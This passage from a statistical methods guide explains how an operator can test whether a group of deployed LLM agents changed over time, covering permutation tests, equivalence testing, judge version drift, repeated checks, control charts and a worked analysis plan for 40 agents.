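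Clustering agents unnecessarily reduces a test's power but doesn't make it invalid. *DOMIC* (2026) proves this for tests that shuffle blocks of a time series, as long as the analyst fixes the block length in advance. The clusters must still be independent of one another, and grouping agents by base model doesn't guarantee that, because agents on different models may read the same news. If a few agents belong to two clusters, for instance because they send requests to two models, the operator can leave them out.

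Another option is to analyse each base model separately. If 20 agents on one model changed and 20 on another did not, the operator should start by looking at what happened to the first model. To draw a conclusion about models in general, the operator can average the agents on each model and treat each average as one data point. Hurlbert recommends this kind of averaging as the simplest and least error-prone analysis, but it hides changes in the spread among agents on the same model.

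### Repeating the whole population

When agents interact, researchers can run the whole population several times. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) describes 30 runs of a simulated technology forum, each lasting 30 simulated days and using a different random seed. It reports confidence intervals calculated from the variation between runs, not between individual agents or posts.

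Repeated runs solve the problem of interaction between agents but not the problem of a shared model, because an update to the model would change all 30 runs together. Repetition helps only if it repeats whatever makes the agents depend on one another. The operator therefore needs data from several updates to draw conclusions about updates in general, and the same applies to half-years.

To check whether interaction caused a change, the operator could keep copies of the agents with the same model, tools and data, but prevent them from exchanging messages. If the copies change as much as the originals, interaction is probably not the main cause. A significance test would need several interacting populations and several isolated ones, because each population counts as only one unit.

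Companies usually have only one deployed population, so they would have to build the others in a test environment. Suppose a company can run 64 agents there. If the test swaps the "before" and "after" labels for a whole population at a time, eight separate populations of eight can give a p-value as low as 0.008, while one population of 64 would always give a p-value of 1.

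## Using the tests in evaluation: repeated checks, expected drift and what to report

If the swap test gives a p-value of 0.001 in September, the operator of the 40 agents has good evidence that the group's answers changed. The p-value doesn't show how large the change is, whether it harms customers or what caused it.

### Size, direction and harm

Even a tiny change can give a small p-value if the group is large. The test statistic δ is hard to interpret too, because its units depend on the embedding model and the number of queries. Dividing it by the distance between the months gives a figure without units:

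relative size = δ / (2 × average distance from one agent's March point to a different agent's September point)

Apart from estimation error, the relative size lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 when the distribution is the same in both months, and 1 when there is no spread within either month but the two months have different locations. The six agents that started between 0 and 0.5 and moved by 1 have a relative size of 0.77. The six that started between 0 and 10 and moved by 3 have a relative size of 0.07, because they were so spread out to begin with.

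Even this figure does not show what kind of change a customer would see. Bridgeford and Helm suggest relating the axes of the joint space to outside measures such as task performance or safety violations, which could separate harmless rewording from changes that matter. Until someone does that, the operator needs at least one plain score alongside the joint space, such as the number of refunds an agent approves out of 20. Someone should also read a sample of answers to the queries that changed most, without knowing which month each answer came from.

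A plain score also allows a confidence interval, a range of values for the true change that are compatible with the data. For a claim about agents of this kind, the sample is the 40 agents:

95% interval = average change ± 2.02 × (standard deviation of the 40 changes) / √40

If the agents approve 0.8 more refunds on average and the standard deviation is 2, the interval runs from 0.16 to 1.44. The formula assumes that the agents change independently. If they share base models, the interval needs the clustering described earlier.

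### Showing that little has changed

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that the agents are stable, so an operator who wants to claim stability needs an equivalence test, whose starting assumption is that the agents have changed. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes this as shifting the burden of proof.

The operator first chooses a margin, the smallest change that would matter in practice. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), then tests two null hypotheses:

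- The average change is −margin or lower.
- The average change is +margin or higher.

If the data reject both at the 0.05 level, the operator can conclude that the true average change lies within the margin. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval fits inside the margin. (It is a 90% interval because each test allows a 5% error on one side.)

The table applies a margin of one refund in 20 to five invented results from 40 agents.

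| Average change | Standard deviation of changes | p-value for any change | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.75 | −0.43 to 0.63 | Equivalent |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.90 | −1.23 to 1.43 | Indeterminate |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.016 | 0.13 to 0.67 | Equivalent |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.016 | 0.27 to 1.33 | Indeterminate |
| 2.0 | 2 | below 0.001 | 1.47 to 2.53 | Larger than the margin |

The second row has the highest p-value but is weak evidence of stability. The third and fourth rows have the same p-value but support different conclusions. In the third row, the agents changed, but by too little to matter.

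*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports a result like the one in the third row. Listeners rated two systems on a five-point scale, and the 90% interval for the difference, 0.002 to 0.229, excluded zero but fell within the chosen margin of 0.25.

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, used equivalence testing to study side effects of training. They trained four small language models further on mathematics or programming, then measured unrelated behaviour such as refusing harmful requests and giving truthful answers. With a margin of 5 percentage points, they sorted 60 combinations of model and metric into three classes:

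| Training method | Equivalent | Shifted | Indeterminate | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked solutions | 32 | 18 | 10 | 5.0 points |
| Rewarding answers that pass an automatic check | 47 | 3 | 10 | 1.5 points |

The third class keeps the ten uncertain results in each row from being mistaken for evidence of stability. Some of them may have been unavoidable, because two of the benchmarks had only 250 questions each. If a model fails half of such a set both before and after training, the 90% interval for the difference extends about 7.4 points either way, so even a measured change of zero would be indeterminate. Bringing that margin below 5 points would take about 540 questions.

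The direction of each change also matters. After training by imitation, 28 of the metrics rose and 30 fell, so averaging them all would have hidden most of the change.

Elcock and colleagues ran each combination of model, method and task only once, so their intervals account for the choice of questions but not for differences between training runs. The results are good evidence about these particular trained models but weaker evidence about the two methods.

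The margin needs a reason that doesn't depend on the result. Choosing it after seeing the interval proves nothing, because some margin will always be wide enough to contain the interval. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) also uses 5 points, because the gaps between its better and worse models were 30 to 48 points, and repeats the analysis with margins of 3 and 7. An operator could instead ask the companies that use the agents how many extra refunds they would tolerate.

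Showing that one average is equivalent at both points in time doesn't rule out other changes, such as a wider spread. An operator can't rule them out by reversing the swap test, because its shuffles show the results to expect if nothing changed, while an equivalence test has to be based on the results to expect if the change were exactly as large as the margin.

### When the measuring instrument changes

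Suppose the embedding model gets an update in July and the operator uses the new version only for September's answers. Every September point may move, and the swap test will probably report a change even if the agents repeated their March answers word for word.

To avoid this, the operator should embed the stored answers from both months with a single version of the embedding model. If a judge (a language model that scores answers) is used, a single version should score the March and September answers together, in random order and with the dates removed.

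In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) gave the same research proposals to older and newer versions of three judges to measure how much a new version can change the results. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. Gemma 4 may have been slightly stricter than Gemma 3. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and when it replaced version 3.1, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were different.

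Zhang and Yang say that correcting the scores is enough if a judge has only become more lenient or stricter, but that the old answers need new scores if the judge's ranking of answers has changed. They recommend against using a judge that gives nearly everything the same score. An operator who rescored both months with Mistral Small 3.2 might find no difference only because that judge no longer scores good answers differently from bad ones.

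One proposal is to check a new judge with about 200 calls on material of known quality. The check has to use the same kind of material as the real task, because a judge that fails on one kind may still do well on another, as Mistral Small 3.2 did in telling good code reviews from bad ones.

The operator can also watch for changes in a judge between the two dates. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) regularly has the current judge rescore a fixed set of answers that also have human scores. The answers never change, so only a change in the judge can shift its scores systematically. When Li switched the judge to a different Gemini model, the method identified the change of judge in all 60 runs. When a stricter scoring prompt also disturbed the monitored system's scores, the method gave the right explanation in 110 of 120 runs.

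Rescoring can't correct for a change in sampling settings, because those settings affect the answers themselves. A higher temperature, for example, makes an agent's replicates vary more. If a setting has to change, the operator should collect answers under the old and new settings while both are still available.

### Finding the cause

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports two batches of runs, a month apart, that gave very different results. The agent chose among 11 ways of answering and learned from the verdicts of a judge, GPT-4o. Liu measured how much training on text tasks affected the agent's final preferences on visual tasks. In May, the effect averaged 1.176 over eight runs and was never below 0.738. In June, with the same endpoint name, it was zero in all eight runs.

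Liu reports a permutation p-value below 0.0001. The difference between the two batches is beyond reasonable doubt whether the test was one-sided or two-sided, but an exact two-sided test could not give a value quite that small. There are 12,870 ways to divide 16 runs into two groups of eight, so the smallest exact p-value is 1/12,870, or 0.00008, for a one-sided test that counts only decreases, and 0.00016 for a two-sided test. Liu used 10,000 random shuffles, which would miss both extreme arrangements about a fifth of the time and give a two-sided estimate just under 0.0001.

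The cause is much less certain. Both batches went through a reseller called api2d, and when Liu used a different reseller on 27 June, with the same model name, the effect returned, averaging 1.254 over five runs. A fault at the first reseller, or a different model behind the same name, would explain this at least as well as a silent OpenAI update to GPT-4o, which Liu calls the only plausible explanation.

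The zeros are suspicious because the agent picks its strategies at random, so even a judge with no preference should leave small differences between runs. If the values are exactly zero, perhaps no usable verdicts reached the agent and its preferences never changed. Stored copies of the judge's raw replies would show whether this happened.

The group test can't identify a cause either. Even "a change of model" can mean several things, and Chauvin and colleagues list further training, quantization, distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) and a new system prompt.

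An operator who kept the March model and the March database can change one part at a time. Suppose the average number of refunds approved is as follows:

| | March database | September database |
|---|---|---|
| March model | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| September model | 11.8 | 12.0 |

The new model alone accounts for 1.8 of the 2.0 increase, and the new database alone for 0.1. The remaining 0.1 appears only when both are new. If the provider has withdrawn the March model, the operator can compare agents that used it with agents on other models, although the two sets may differ in other ways. Control queries help rule out general drift, as they did in the Congress experiment.

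### Checking more than once

An operator who runs 13 independent tests at a cut-off of 0.05 has a 49% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing changes (1 − 0.95¹³). Tests of consecutive intervals are not quite independent, because every date except the first and last is used in two tests. Unusual noise on one date can therefore produce two false alarms in a row.

The Bonferroni correction lowers the cut-off for 13 planned tests to 0.0038, which the swap test can reach only with at least ten agents. Holm's correction needs all the results at once, so an operator who must act on each result as it arrives cannot use it.

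If the number of checks is open-ended, the operator can use cut-offs that never add up to more than 0.05, such as 0.025, 0.0125, 0.00625 and so on. These shrink so quickly that the tenth would be about 0.00005, and the test would need more than 20,000 shuffles to produce a p-value that small.

Repeated checks can raise many false alarms if the test doesn't account for them. Li tested the common practice of recalculating a significance test on the latest window of data whenever a new observation arrives, with the cut-off fixed at 0.05. This raised a false alarm on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed. In another experiment, where a change did occur, 16 of the method's 60 alarms came before it.

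Sequential tests allow an operator to look at the results at any time. The betting test with a tolerance, described earlier for single models, is one example. For a group, the operator could start with a wealth of 1 and multiply it after each check by

1 / (2√p)

where p is the p-value from that check. If nothing ever changes, this multiplier averages at most 1, so the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Two p-values of 0.01 in a row would multiply the wealth by 5 twice and raise an alarm, while a p-value of 0.5 would reduce it by about 30%. Each check needs its own replicates, because September answers that served in one comparison would bias the next.

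*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists possible responses to an alarm, including recalibration, an audit, human review and suspending a single feature. An operator who chooses the response beforehand can also judge how many false alarms are acceptable. Extra human review every few months is much less disruptive than shutting down 40 agents.

### When change is expected

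An agent that learns from customers or reads the news should answer some questions differently over time, so a test for any change at all will eventually reject its null hypothesis. Bridgeford and Helm call whether the agents have changed at all a zeroth-order question. The first-order question is whether the change is unusual for these agents, and answering it requires a record of how much they normally change.

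*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) describes a simulation in which five agents asked one another questions. Ten of the 50 questions had answers that changed over time. Agents that never replaced an answer they already had soon settled into a stable pattern, but their accuracy on the changing questions fell to about 20%. Agents that kept updating their memories did much better.

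Helm and colleagues use a control chart, a method that factories have long used to monitor production. They first calculate how far the whole set of agents' points moved between every two dates, and use multidimensional scaling to reduce this to one number per date. The chart raises an alarm when the newest number falls outside

baseline average ± 3 × baseline standard deviation

A fixed baseline always uses the same early period, and in the simulation it produced repeated alarms as the agents learned. A rolling baseline uses only the most recent dates, here the last 200, and most later values stayed within its limits. But a rolling baseline can miss a gradual change because it shifts along with the agents' behaviour, so each new date is worth comparing with a fixed reference too.

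If the values are independent and follow a bell curve, and the baseline is long, limits of three standard deviations give a false-alarm rate of about 0.27% per check. With only 12 earlier values, the rate is about 1.5% by Helm and colleagues' formula. Collecting 12 values from half-yearly checks would also take six years, so a control chart needs a smaller query set that the agents answer every week or month.

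Their method also calculates the map from all dates at once, so adding a new date can change the values for earlier dates. Live monitoring would therefore need a map with fixed axes.

A simpler alternative to a significance test is a drift score, which summarises behaviour in one number. The Agent Stability Index in *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) combines 12 measures, including similarity of answers, choice of tools and agreement between agents. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. An index that stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions counts as drift.

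Such a score can help an operator decide where to look, but its threshold has no known false-positive rate. The score can also miss large changes because three measures, including how often a human has to intervene, have a combined weight of only 0.20. If all three fell to 0 and the others stayed perfect, the index would be 0.80 and would not trigger an alarm.

Rath's results come from 847 simulated workflows, so they don't show how often real agents drift. In the simulation, drift cut the task success rate from 87.3% to 50.6%, a result that depends on how the simulation models drift.

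No AI laboratory, independent evaluator or AI safety institute appears to have published a group-level test of deployed agents in 2026, though some may run such tests privately. The wider field of AI monitoring is also at an early stage. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a March report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, records repeated calls from practitioners for guidance on methods, and its abstract describes best practices and validated methods as nascent.

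### A plan for the 40 agents

The operator should write the plan before collecting any September answers. The numbers below are examples, and a different operator would have reasons to choose others.

The first decision is what the result should be about. Here the operator wants to know whether these 40 agents changed between March and September. A claim about other agents would need the clustered analysis, so the plan also lists each agent's base model. It then fixes:

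- the queries: 60 drawn at random from real customer questions, 20 refund requests, 10 attempts to obtain private data and 10 control questions whose answers should not change
- two main tests on the 60 customer questions, one using the energy distance and one using the average move, each with a cut-off of 0.025 and 9,999 shuffles
- a margin of one refund in 20 for the equivalence test
- the rule for choosing the number of dimensions, and a second analysis with three more
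- what to do about agents that leave, and who acts on each possible result

In March, every agent answers every query 25 times, five times on each of five days. The operator repeats the round a week later. Comparing the two March rounds shows how much the results vary when nothing should have changed. A significant difference between them points to a fault in the procedure or an unexpected change, and the operator should find the cause before relying on a September comparison. A single comparison of the March rounds can't confirm that the false-positive rate is 5%.

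In September, the operator runs one more round with the same settings. The three rounds take 300,000 calls, which would cost $15,000 at five cents each. For every answer, the operator stores the raw text, the date, the model name, the provider, the sampling settings and any documents the agent retrieved. Where the provider allows it, they also keep a working copy of the March model and database.

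The operator starts by embedding the first March round and the September round with the same version of the embedding model and confirming that the judge still separates good answers from bad ones. The operator then runs the two main tests, calculates the interval for refunds, and counts leaks on the private-data questions separately. Finally, the operator runs the agent-level tests with Holm's correction.

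The wording of the conclusion depends on the combination of results:

| Result | What the operator can write |
|---|---|
| A main test is significant, and the 90% interval for refunds is 0.27 to 1.33 | The agents changed. They approve more refunds on average, but the data do not settle whether the increase exceeds one in 20. |
| Neither main test is significant, and the 90% interval is −0.43 to 0.63 | We found no change in the group's answers. The average number of refunds approved changed by less than one in 20. |
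| Neither main test is significant, and the 90% interval is −1.23 to 1.43 | We found no change, but the data are too imprecise to show that refund approvals are stable. |
| The control questions changed as much as the others | Something affected all the answers. We are checking the settings, the provider and the embedding model before drawing a conclusion about customers. |

The operator should report the conclusion, the relative size of the change, the intervals and the p-value of every planned test, including tests that showed no change. Readers also need the number of agents and base models, the full query list and the versions of the embedding model and judge. If the operator suggests a cause, they should give the comparison that supports it or say that it hasn't been tested. If they departed from the plan after seeing the September answers, they should report the results of both the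 planned and the revised analysis.
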